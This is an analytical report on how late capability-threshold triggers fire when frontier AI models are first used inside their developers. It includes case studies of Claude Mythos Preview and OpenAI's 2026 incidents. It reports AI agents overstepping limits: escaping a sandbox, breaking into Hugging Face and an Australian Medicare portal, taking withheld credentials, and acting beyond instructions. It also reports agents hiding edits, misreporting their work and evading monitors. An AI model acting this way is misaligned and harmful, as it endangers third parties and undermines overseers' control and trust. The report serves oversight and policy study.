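# Do capability thresholds trigger in time when a new AI model is first used inside its developer?

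## What a trigger is, and where the delay arises

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which a company or a law requires some action, such as tighter security or a report to a government agency. These thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build them. The company's own staff usually work with a new frontier model for weeks or months before outsiders can use it. They write code with it, run experiments and increasingly use it to build the next model, a practice called AI research automation. A threshold is useful during this period only if its trigger, the event that makes the duty take effect, happens early enough, and many triggers happen only at the end.

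### Use inside the company comes first

Internal use means using a model for real work inside the company that developed it. For counting days, it begins on the date the model becomes available for such work beyond the team testing it (first internal use). Public release makes a model generally available to outside users. A company can also stop at limited release, which gives access to a few selected partners.

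Researchers define internal use differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, counts only systems available exclusively to their developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. The wider definition suits decisions about what a company should disclose, but the narrow case is the hard one for timing, because no customer, journalist or independent researcher has yet had a chance to try the model.

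There are few public figures on the length of this period. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) put it at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and believe it has since become shorter, but their evidence for the change is weak. Their three-week figure for GPT-5 is how long METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had access for testing, and OpenAI's staff may have had the model for longer. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks before its announcement in April 2026.

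Stix and colleagues argue that the most advanced AI systems will run first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour, they say, so a model that could do their work might be worth more in-house than on sale. And if the first company to reach a certain level of capability can take the whole market, selling access early only helps its rivals. In April 2025 this was mostly a forecast, and they acknowledged how little public evidence they had. In later interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the matter expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, while 20% expected public release. The sample is small, and participants also named pressures to release models, including the need for revenue. But the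 possibility matters because a rule that takes effect at release would never apply to a model that stays internal.

A trigger at release comes too late for dangers that arise while a model is still inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay of January 2025, contrasts AI models with cars and drugs, which are tested before sale because the buyer bears most of the risk. A powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, even before release. Thieves could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and put them to harmful use. An employee could misuse the model. AI agents, which are models that act through software tools with little supervision, could pursue goals that nobody gave them, for instance by sabotaging research or copying their own weights to outside computers. By the time a model is tested shortly before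 release, these risks have been present for weeks. METR therefore asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast them before training. It granted that testing before release is still necessary to guard against misuse by outsiders.

These risks begin at different times. Theft becomes possible as soon as the weights exist. It is also the risk that withdrawing a model from customers or staff does least to reduce, because someone can still take the weights while the company holds them under weak security. Misuse by employees becomes possible when they get access. Agents could misbehave during training, before first internal use. Delaney and colleagues add that outsiders would probably find an internal model no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. The weeks of internal use therefore count as exposed time, but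 the risk of theft is a poor reason to think them worse than the weeks after release. The 2025 essay offered no cases of misbehaving agents, though METR's *Progress Report* (2026), based on access to internal models at four companies, judges a small "rogue deployment" by such agents plausible.

### Thresholds and their triggers

By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier models, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of them. Companies are most often concerned about help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A threshold is usually a description in words. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for example, is the point at which a model meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training to create a known biological threat. Someone then has to judge whether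 the test results meet that description.

Crossing a threshold may not trigger every requirement at once. At the "High" level of OpenAI's policy, the company must have security controls during development but needs safeguards against severe harm only before release. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A company could therefore find in the first week of internal use that its model is at "High" and still have until release to finish much of the work.

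Four kinds of event can serve as a trigger:

- **Release.** Everyone can observe it, and it comes after internal use has run its course.
- **A calendar date.** California and New York, for instance, provide for quarterly summaries of internal risk. If first internal use falls at random within a 90-day cycle, the next date is 45 days away on average and 90 at worst.
- **Training compute**, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model. California's law covers models above 10^26 operations. A developer can foresee the figure from its own plans, so a duty of this kind can begin before anyone uses the model.
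- **A finding that the model has reached a capability threshold.** Here the duty waits until someone has run the tests and someone has drawn the conclusion.

Only a finding responds to the ability itself. Compute measures the size of the effort, but a developer can later make a model more capable with better tools or further training on specialised data, which may add little to total compute. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a trade-off between kinds of trigger. Regulators can verify a mechanical limit, but it may catch too many systems or too few. Criteria based on what a system does are better targeted but depend on what the company reports about itself. Rules can also combine triggers. Delaney and colleagues propose a full report within 14 days whenever a riskier internal system significantly undermines the developer's existing argument for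 safety, plus a quarterly report to catch small changes that add up.

### Three parts of the delay

The total delay is the time from first internal use until the people meant to respond learn what the model can do. It has three parts. *Detection* runs from first internal use until testing shows the ability. *Decision* runs from the test result until the company declares that the model has reached the threshold. *Reporting* runs from the declaration until someone outside the company hears of it.

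Public health agencies already divide delays in this way. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, a study of outbreaks in Liberia, describes a 2021 target under which health workers should detect a suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the authorities within 1 day of detection, and have early response measures in place within 7 days of notification. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, which covers five countries, calculates each part as the difference between two dates and counts an outbreak as a success only if it meets all the limits. Measuring each part separately helps to locate bottlenecks, since a faster laboratory won't shorten the delay if a report is waiting on an official's desk.

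Detection can take no time if the company tests the model before giving staff access, but it can also take a very long time. Stix and colleagues suspect that developers often learn what an internal system can do by working with it, and so notice a safety problem only after something has gone wrong. Tests can also mislead. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international review of the science, some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A company may then test on the first day and find nothing, so no deadline for responding would start.

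A report that arrives before the harm may still be too late, because the people who receive it need time to act. Economists make a similar distinction when they study how governments respond to a downturn. Econlib's *What do you mean by policy lags* lists the recognition, implementation and impact lags found in textbooks. In an example of the recognition lag from Lumen Learning's *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective*, a recession began in the United States in July 1990, but members of the central bank's policy committee noticed the slowdown only in late October. The total delay of an AI trigger resembles the recognition lag, and the implementation and impact lags together correspond to the time needed to act.

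The remaining quantity is the response window, the time from first internal use to the harm or change that the trigger is meant to precede. A trigger works in time if

total delay + time needed to act < response window.

Each kind of harm has its own window, and nobody knows its length in advance, so any judgment about whether a threshold triggers in time relies on an estimate. For theft of the model's weights, the window may be zero or negative, because a thief could steal them before the model is first used internally. In that case, any report made after first internal use would be too late.

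In an invented example, a company gives all its engineers access to a new model on 11 January 2027. On 1 February its testers find that the model can break into hospital networks without human help. On 15 February a safety committee declares that the model has reached the company's threshold for cyberattacks, and on 1 March the company tells a government agency. Detection took 21 days, decision 14 and reporting 14, for a total delay of 49 days. The agency then needs 30 days to get the hospitals to fix their weak points, so they are ready on day 79. On 12 April, day 91, criminals attack with a stolen copy of the model. The warning was in time, because the hospitals had been ready for 12 days. If the attack had come on 15 March, the hospitals would still have been vulnerable, even though the agency had known of the danger for two weeks.

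The same company could have been under a rule with a different trigger. The attack stays on day 91.

| Trigger | Agency hears from the company | Day (first internal use = 0) | Hospitals ready | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 28 September 2026 | −105 | No date: the notice gives only the size of the training run | No |
| Finding | 1 March 2027 | 49 | Day 79 | Yes |
| Calendar date (end of quarter) | 31 March 2027 | 79 | Day 109 | No |
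| Release | 10 May 2027 | 119 | Day 149 | No |

The compute notice comes by far the earliest and lets the agency start asking questions in September, but it does not end the total delay, because the agency still does not know what the model can do. Under the calendar rule, the delay depends on when the reporting date happens to fall, and an earlier date is not always better. If the engineers had received the model on 11 March, with the same intervals afterwards, the quarterly report would have fallen on day 20, one day before the testers found anything, and the next one on day 111.

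### Where the rules leave gaps

The invented case assumes a clear starting date, a model that doesn't change after testing, and an agency that hears about it. Kwon and Casper give reasons to doubt each assumption. They compared the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, the laws of California and New York, and a bill in the US Congress as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps. Because they studied only the wording of the rules, they show where an internal system could escape oversight but not how many have.

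Unclear scope is one of the gaps. Rules for products assume that a company develops a product before deploying it. A model that speeds up work on its successor is in use and under development at the same time, and a company can describe it as research. Some rules exempt research, some define deployment as access for outsiders, and others cover internal use without specifying how much of it counts. Kwon and Casper also point out that there may be no moment of deployment inside a company. Staff try a model on a few tasks, give it more permissions, and after some weeks rely on it. A trigger at first internal use therefore needs to be defined by an event with a clear date, such as the day when access extends beyond the testing team. If a rule applies only after "extensive" use, people can dispute when that use began.

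Another gap arises because assessments happen at fixed times while systems keep changing. Customers want stable versions of a product, but engineers inside the company can train a model further, connect it to new tools or split it into several variants on any working day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March its abilities may be quite different, although no single change was large enough, by the company's own criteria, to require disclosure. A January finding that the model is below a threshold is weak evidence about the model in March, and the work of detecting a crossing has in effect started over without anyone noticing. More frequent assessments would shorten the delay. Triggers tied to changes in ability would follow the system more closely, but under current rules the company decides which changes are material.

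Finally, regulators cannot see which models a company is using internally. An agency can learn about a released model without the company's cooperation, through users' complaints, researchers' tests, press reports and competitors' scrutiny. Internal use produces none of these. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which an agency needs to know a system's training compute, abilities and uses to show that it has authority over the system, but cannot demand that information until it has shown that it has authority. The power to request documents helps only if the agency knows what to request and from whom. Accident reports arrive after the harm has occurred. Employees who speak up may be the only reliable source on whether a company has broken the rules, and they risk their careers by doing so.

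Companies can fairly object to closing this gap by disclosure alone, because evaluation results and details of internal use can contain trade secrets that a regulator might leak. Broad rules could also burden ordinary research. Kwon and Casper take both concerns seriously and set out options without choosing among them. They note that other industries have accepted earlier scrutiny. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial protocols before and during testing, long before they have a product to sell.

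## Claude Mythos Preview: six weeks from internal use to announcement

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates first internal use to 24 February, 42 days earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | Internal use begins after a 24-hour review. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy takes effect on the same day. |
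| Some weeks before 7 April | Not public | Launch partners get access. |
| 2 April | 37 | Version 3.1 of the policy takes effect. |
| 7 April | 42 | Anthropic announces the model and publishes the system card and a separate risk assessment. |

The date of the partners' access is the least certain. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the danger that the model acts against people's intentions, confirms that staff had the model before a small group of outside customers did. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing, in which partners use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that many partners had been using the model "for several weeks". If "several" means at least three, those partners had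 access by 17 March, day 21.

The total delay was therefore shorter for some people than for others. The launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose operating systems and browsers run on most of the world's computers. Many of the partners could look for flaws before the public knew about the model. Government organisations also tested it before Anthropic finished its risk assessment, though the company gives no dates. Software maintainers outside these groups waited the full 42 days.

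Anthropic found in testing that the model could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and exploit them without human help, so it chose a limited release. It hasn't published the date of the finding or of the decision, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the six weeks went to detection, decision and reporting.

### A 24-hour review before first internal use

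With earlier models, Anthropic's staff could start using a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview improved so much in training that the company limited the first deployable version to a small testing group for 24 hours. Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems before other staff ran it in tools such as Claude Code, where a model writes and executes software with little supervision.

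Specialists in alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (reading a model's internal computations) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments side by side. They included:

- an automated audit, in which another AI model puts the new one through many invented situations, and a variant that suppressed the new model's awareness of being in a test;
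- a replay of one week of real prompts from Anthropic's internal coding agents;
- tests of the model's ability to evade safeguards, and checks for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities;
- a measurement of how much the model can work out without writing its reasoning down;
- a look at its recent behaviour in training;
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

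The team found no sign that the model consistently pursued goals of its own and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block. The model had refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure, and had once told the user about malicious instructions in its setup instead of following them.

Mythos Preview also showed warning signs. It was clearly better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads the written reasoning might miss a bad plan. It sometimes misrepresented its work by reporting steps it had not carried out or by submitting mathematical proofs it had identified as wrong.

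Anthropic describes the exercise as a coarse check for the most acute dangers, and admits that it missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model under monitoring. The review did not test the model hard enough in long sessions of independent work, where the company expected the worst problems, and the automated auditor has trouble simulating very long sessions convincingly. Restricting the model to a few testers was safer but limited the variety of situations in which it was tested. The 24-hour deadline led reviewers to focus on blatant failures. Anthropic also concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier version to fix technical problems beforehand.

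A one-day review like this one can rule out only faults that are fairly common or easy to provoke. Anthropic's monitoring of ordinary internal use found clear cases of the model covering up its own misconduct in fewer than one in a million Claude Code sessions. If an event has probability p in each session, and sessions are independent, testers need about 3/p sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or about three million sessions when p is one in a million. Tests that deliberately provoke the behaviour can find it in fewer sessions, which is why Anthropic is investing in more realistic ones.

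The review also focused mainly on how the model was inclined to behave and was not meant to determine whether the model had reached a capability threshold. It could stop or delay internal use, which a report to outsiders after the fact cannot do, but people outside the company learned nothing from it until April.

### What Anthropic did not know on 24 February

Staff used the early versions widely, and over the following weeks Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it shut down every similar job that colleagues were running, despite explicit warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal code on a public web page against the user's wishes. Several times it searched the memory of running programs and found passwords or access keys that the company had deliberately withheld. After finding a way to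 edit files without permission, it made sure its changes would not appear in the project's history.

The best-known incident took place in a test in which a simulated user told the model to try to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, gaining broad internet access along the way, and then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Its weights were on separate, better-protected systems, and it showed no ability to reach them.

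Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was taking reckless shortcuts on its assigned tasks, not pursuing a hidden aim. All the severe incidents involved early versions, and the company changed its training several times in response. But it writes that it was "not aware of the level of risk" from these versions when it first used them. In about 0.01% of training episodes, the model had succeeded in getting around network restrictions to download material that made its task easier. Anthropic had noticed loosely similar behaviour but could not tell whether it would carry over to real work. Its automated audits could not imitate long sessions on networked computers, and they did not clearly show how serious the behaviour might become.

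In the risk update, the company also reports that it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It considers these errors tolerable at the current level of ability but unacceptable for much more capable models. It had not evaluated the barriers around its most autonomous internal agents against the main dangers it was assessing, and it thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of those barriers. It judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

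That verdict is consistent with Anthropic's description of the model as its best-aligned so far, because a model that misbehaves less often can still be more dangerous if each failure does more damage. People also give a reliable model more freedom and watch it less. Mythos Preview had done better than Claude Opus 4.6 on most tests of a model's inclinations, so a company that looked only at those results would have concluded that the risk had fallen.

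The response window for incidents of this kind was shorter than 42 days, because they happened before the public learned of the model. The damage was modest, and Anthropic could respond without outside help. It had also shared early versions with some outside pilot users, who reported no serious incidents. But any harm that required a response from the public, or from an agency that had not been told about the model, would have come before the warning.

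### A 30-day clock with no fixed start

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains four capability thresholds. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. Another covers AI systems with the access and ability to commit serious sabotage, and the last covers automated research.

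These thresholds prompted little action in the case of Mythos Preview. None of them covers cyberattacks, the capability that most alarmed Anthropic, and the company says its decision against general release did not stem from the policy. Anthropic judged that the sabotage threshold applied to Mythos Preview, but also to some earlier models. It concluded that the threshold for automated AI research did not yet apply, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

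What remained was section 3.1, which sets the timing of publications. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a discussion of how a new model changes the latest risk analysis in two situations:

- when it publicly deploys a model that it determines to be significantly more capable than those in the latest report;
- within 30 days of "determining" that a model in internal use is in scope.

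An internal model is in scope if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks of the kinds the thresholds cover, beyond those of the company's public models. At a minimum, this includes any model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

The 30 days start when Anthropic makes the determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it. If Anthropic makes it d days after first internal use, the discussion is due on day d + 30. The table applies this formula to Mythos Preview.

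| Anthropic determines that the model is in scope on | Discussion due by | Publication on 7 April would be |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February (day 0) | 26 March (day 30) | 12 days late |
| 7 March (day 11) | 6 April (day 41) | 1 day late |
| 8 March (day 12) | 7 April (day 42) | on time |
| 24 March (day 28) | 23 April (day 58) | 16 days early |
| Never | No date | not required by this clause |

The LessWrong post gives 25 March as the earliest possible deadline because it counts 24 February as the first of the 30 days. The one-day difference matters only if Anthropic made its determination on 8 March.

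The regular risk reports do not close this gap. They must cover every public model, but an internal model only if Anthropic has made the same determination. The policy also provides for a review of decisions to use in-scope models internally between reports, but this review depends on the same determination and happens after the decisions are made.

One argument for starting the clock late is that Anthropic learned much of what it published in April from six weeks of use. A discussion written in the first days would have repeated the mistaken confidence of the 24-hour review. A deadline of 30 days after first internal use would have allowed for most of that learning, but it would have brought publication forward by only 12 days. It would help more with a model that stays internal for half a year, where the existing clause might never require anything.

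### The dispute over compliance

The LessWrong post says Anthropic may have breached section 3.1 in two ways. It argues that the company probably broke the rule on public deployment by giving launch partners access without publishing a discussion, but that it is unclear whether the company also broke the 30-day rule.

The charge about public deployment depends on what the term means, and version 3.0 does not define it. In the system card, Anthropic cites the duty that applies when it releases a significantly more capable model, and says that Mythos Preview is such a model. The author infers that Anthropic regarded the April launch, which included more than 40 additional organisations, as a public deployment. In that case the launch partners' earlier access should have counted as well. Those companies run so much of the internet that a misbehaving model could do enormous damage from inside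 them, and the author sees no principled reason to treat the two groups differently.

A commenter under the post suggests a simpler reading, that a deployment is public when members of the public can use the model, and no member of the public could in April. The passage in the system card might be left over from when Anthropic still planned a general release. Another reader objects that the policy would then not cover access for selected partners, even though it covers both internal use and general availability.

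Anthropic's own wording supports both sides. It writes of deciding to "release the model to a small number of partners", but says in a system card footnote that the model "has not been released". The post does not discuss this footnote, which, together with the ordinary meaning of "public", makes the charge weaker than the author believes. But if Anthropic is right, the duty at public deployment did not apply on 7 April either. In that case, unless the 30-day clause applied, the company published its risk discussion by choice and could have kept the model with its partners for months without publishing one.

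The 30-day charge depends on whether and when Mythos Preview came into scope. Anthropic acknowledged that the model's risk was higher than that of previous models and that its abilities could significantly affect the earlier assessment. Staff were using it extensively as an autonomous agent. The author asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether the model was in scope. Its response described a strong case that it was, but the author disagreed with several of the arguments and with how firmly the response stated its conclusion.

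Anthropic could reasonably argue that the risk, or the increase in it, was too small to count as "significant", and that extensive use as an agent isn't necessarily large-scale, fully autonomous research. In the risk update, Anthropic also writes that the model's willingness to take forbidden shortcuts does not imply "a significantly elevated risk" of serious harm, though this concerns only one tendency. Even if the model was in scope, Anthropic met the deadline as long as it reached that conclusion on or after 8 March, but it has not stated whether it ever did.

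Nobody can tell from the public evidence whether Anthropic met the 30-day deadline. For a reader who wants to know whether the trigger works, this is a more serious problem than a delay of a few days. The author thinks the details matter little to the larger dangers of AI, but argues that a company that can't follow its own checklist is unlikely to do better with harder judgments made under pressure.

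No reply from Anthropic appears in the discussion under the post. The company has admitted lateness before. Anthropic (2026) reports, in a review of its first year under the policy on its policy updates page, that it completed one set of evaluations three days after a three-month interval had ended. It could measure that delay because the interval had a fixed start.

### Later versions of the policy

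Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1, which took effect five days before the announcement, changed the test for internal models. According to the LessWrong post, the test now compared them with models in a prior risk report, rather than with the company's public models as in version 3.0. Anthropic's log of changes lists two other clarifications, on automated research and on its freedom to pause development, along with smaller edits for style and clarity. Version 3.2, of 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, more power over outside reviews. Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the rules for updates on individual models.

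The result can be read in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July. The company must still publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model meets the test, and there is still no deadline for determining it. The test itself has changed in three ways:

- It covers only risks from misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and from automated research. Greater ability to help with biological weapons no longer starts the clock during internal use.
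- The risks must "significantly exceed" those of earlier models. This settles part of the April dispute, because the word now clearly refers to the size of the increase.
- The comparison is with every model whose risks of these kinds Anthropic has publicly analysed, including models that are not on general sale. Since the company has published such an analysis of Mythos Preview, a later internal model must be significantly riskier than Mythos Preview to qualify. Under version 3.0 it would have been enough to exceed the public models.

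The last two changes save Anthropic from repeating an analysis that readers already have, and make a series of small steps less likely to trigger a publication. "Publicly deploy" is still undefined, so whether partner access counts is as unclear as it was in April.

Version 3.4 also lets a risk report describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic says it wants these reports to be thorough and had found it difficult to include very recent events at short notice. A model that enters internal use during those 30 days can be missing from the report, and the next report may be six months away. The separate 30-day update would cover the model, but only after a determination. A newer version of the policy may exist, because ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks such documents, lists one dated 14 August 2026.

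In the system card, Anthropic promised to repeat the review before using later models internally, with rehearsals and more tests inside the tools its staff actually use. It also expected to redo its risk analysis for new training runs that could change the result. In the changelog in version 3.4 and its online log up to May, Anthropic neither reports repeating the review nor gives a date of first internal use for a later model. The policy still does not require such a review, so Anthropic could shorten or drop it without breaking the policy.

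## OpenAI in 2026: incidents during internal use and the "Critical" cyber rating

Anthropic's policy had no capability threshold for cyberattacks when Claude Mythos Preview proved so good at them, but OpenAI's policy did. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the highest level of that threshold, and it immediately restricted its own work on the model. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of a private company and of the Australian government during internal tests, and no capability threshold had alerted anyone in either case.

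### Two levels for cyberattacks

OpenAI introduced the policy, its *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. Both of the framework's cyber levels refer to zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about.

A model is at "High", OpenAI explains in a post on cyber defence, if it can develop such exploits for remote use against well-defended systems, or if it gives meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. It reaches "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

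- Without human help, it can find flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

The full duty to have safeguards begins at release unless a model is found to be "Critical", in which case it also covers the weeks of internal use before release. According to OpenAI's announcement of the revision, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

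*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, welcomed the attention to misaligned models in internal use. But it found little about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so did not consider the framework much of a commitment. It also expressed moderate concern about the thresholds, especially the one for cyberattacks.

OpenAI has made up for some of this vagueness by acting before it is certain. It began to plan as though each new model could reach "High", and in February 2026 it launched the first model it treated as "High" for cyberattacks. This precaution shortens the part of the delay spent deciding, because OpenAI doesn't have to wait for proof.

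Most dates in the table come from OpenAI's own posts. The Australian dates come from government papers that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises, and the start date of Astra's release comes from AFP's (2026) *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*.

| Date in 2026 | Case | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 May | Mathematics model | OpenAI announces a result by an unreleased model |
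| Late May | Hugging Face | An OpenAI team sees agents reach the internet without permission |
| 19 June | Medicare | An OpenAI agent gets into an Australian government portal |
| 27 June | Hugging Face | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| Several weeks before 20 July | Mathematics model | OpenAI restores limited internal use after a pause |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Agents break into the company's systems |
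| 16 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | Mathematics model | OpenAI discloses the pause |
| 20 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI traces the breach to its own models, and says so publicly the next day |
| 7 August | Astra | OpenAI "cannot rule out" the "Critical" level |
| By 12 August | Medicare | OpenAI has recorded the intrusion internally |
| 26 August | Hugging Face | OpenAI publishes its technical report |
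| 1 September | Astra | OpenAI designates the model "Critical" |
| 3 September | Astra | Release to selected customers begins |
| 10 September | Medicare | OpenAI emails the Australian agency |

### The mathematics model

In May 2026, OpenAI said that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Outsiders learned what the model could do because OpenAI chose to publish the result. OpenAI tracks dangers such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, so mathematical ability alone does not trigger a capability threshold.

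On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had temporarily withdrawn a model from its own staff. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* identifies it as the model behind the May result. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods and had given it to staff for limited, monitored use. It misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests, designed for shorter tasks, had not caught. In one case, OpenAI told it to post results only in the company's chat system, but it submitted them to a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but others working on the same benchmark had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

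After incidents like this one, OpenAI paused internal use. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

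OpenAI does not say when internal use first began or when it was paused, only that renewed use began "several weeks" before the post. If that means at least three weeks, staff had the model back by 29 June, and the public heard of the pause at least three weeks after it ended. The incidents were the first sign of the danger, but only OpenAI knew about them. Other participants in the benchmark could see a good result that came from one incident, but they could not tell from it that a model had disobeyed an order to keep the result private.

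OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company should start with limited, monitored use and be ready to withdraw the model. Anthropic's experience with its 24-hour review supports this. The argument justifies learning from internal use, but it doesn't explain why outsiders had to wait until the model was back in use. OpenAI may have wanted to see first whether the new safeguards worked, and it reports no serious circumvention after the restart.

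### The Hugging Face breach

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for the test's solutions. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test to measure the most the models could do.

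Two models were involved. The main one was an internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated "High", was less involved. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the research model a "pre-release model", which made it sound like a coming product. A week later, OpenAI corrected that impression and said it had deactivated and encrypted the model.

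OpenAI has said repeatedly that Astra took no part in the Hugging Face breach. But Axios reports that on 19 July, during a separate test, another internal model from Astra's family created an administrator credential for itself on OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI had several chances to act before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first unauthorised message between agents was sent on 12 May, 60 days before the break-in, and agents first accessed the internet without authorisation on 26 May, 46 days before. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 27 June, 14 days before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, the security team opened an incident, but its leaders did not grasp that agents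 were communicating with one another. They closed some of the routes the agents had used and let testing resume. The break-in began three days after the repairs were complete.

People had therefore detected the problem about six weeks early, but they could not or did not stop the tests, and those who later handled the incident did not know what they had found. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its automated monitoring did not help because it covered many training runs and most internal coding but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

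Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and gave the first public notice of it on 16 July, five days after the break-in began. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion only on 20 July, while investigating that alarm. The public learned of the connection on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

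It is unclear whether a capability threshold could have worked sooner. OpenAI gives no cyber level for the research model in its August summary. The agents' actions resemble the second condition for "Critical", since they used unknown flaws to attack a real company without human direction. People could dispute whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target. They could also dispute whether the ability belonged to any one model, because hundreds of agents shared discoveries and could together do far more than one alone. A test of a single agent might put a model below the level that a group of its copies would reach.

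A trigger that depends on a finding can also come too late, because the test can cause harm before there is a finding to report. That happened here. Testers switch off the safeguards that would hide a model's ability when they check whether it has reached a threshold. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the breach, but they were off for the test. A clock that starts at first internal use might not have started either, since a test is not real work. Only a duty that applies before testing, such as a requirement, based on training compute or a forecast of ability, to use secure test systems, could have come in time.

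In Transformer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the breach to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not on board. The outside response has mostly come after the breach. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation on 26 August, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena that week. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, which the research model never was.

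### The Medicare portal

Between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time, an OpenAI agent got into a government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* gives the prime minister's date of 18 June, which is consistent because it was still the 18th in the United States. OpenAI had assigned the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. The agent saw non-public statistics and file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen personal records.

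| Part of the delay | Australian dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by OpenAI | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | At most 54 |
| Decision and reporting by OpenAI | 12 August at the latest to 10 September | At least 29 |
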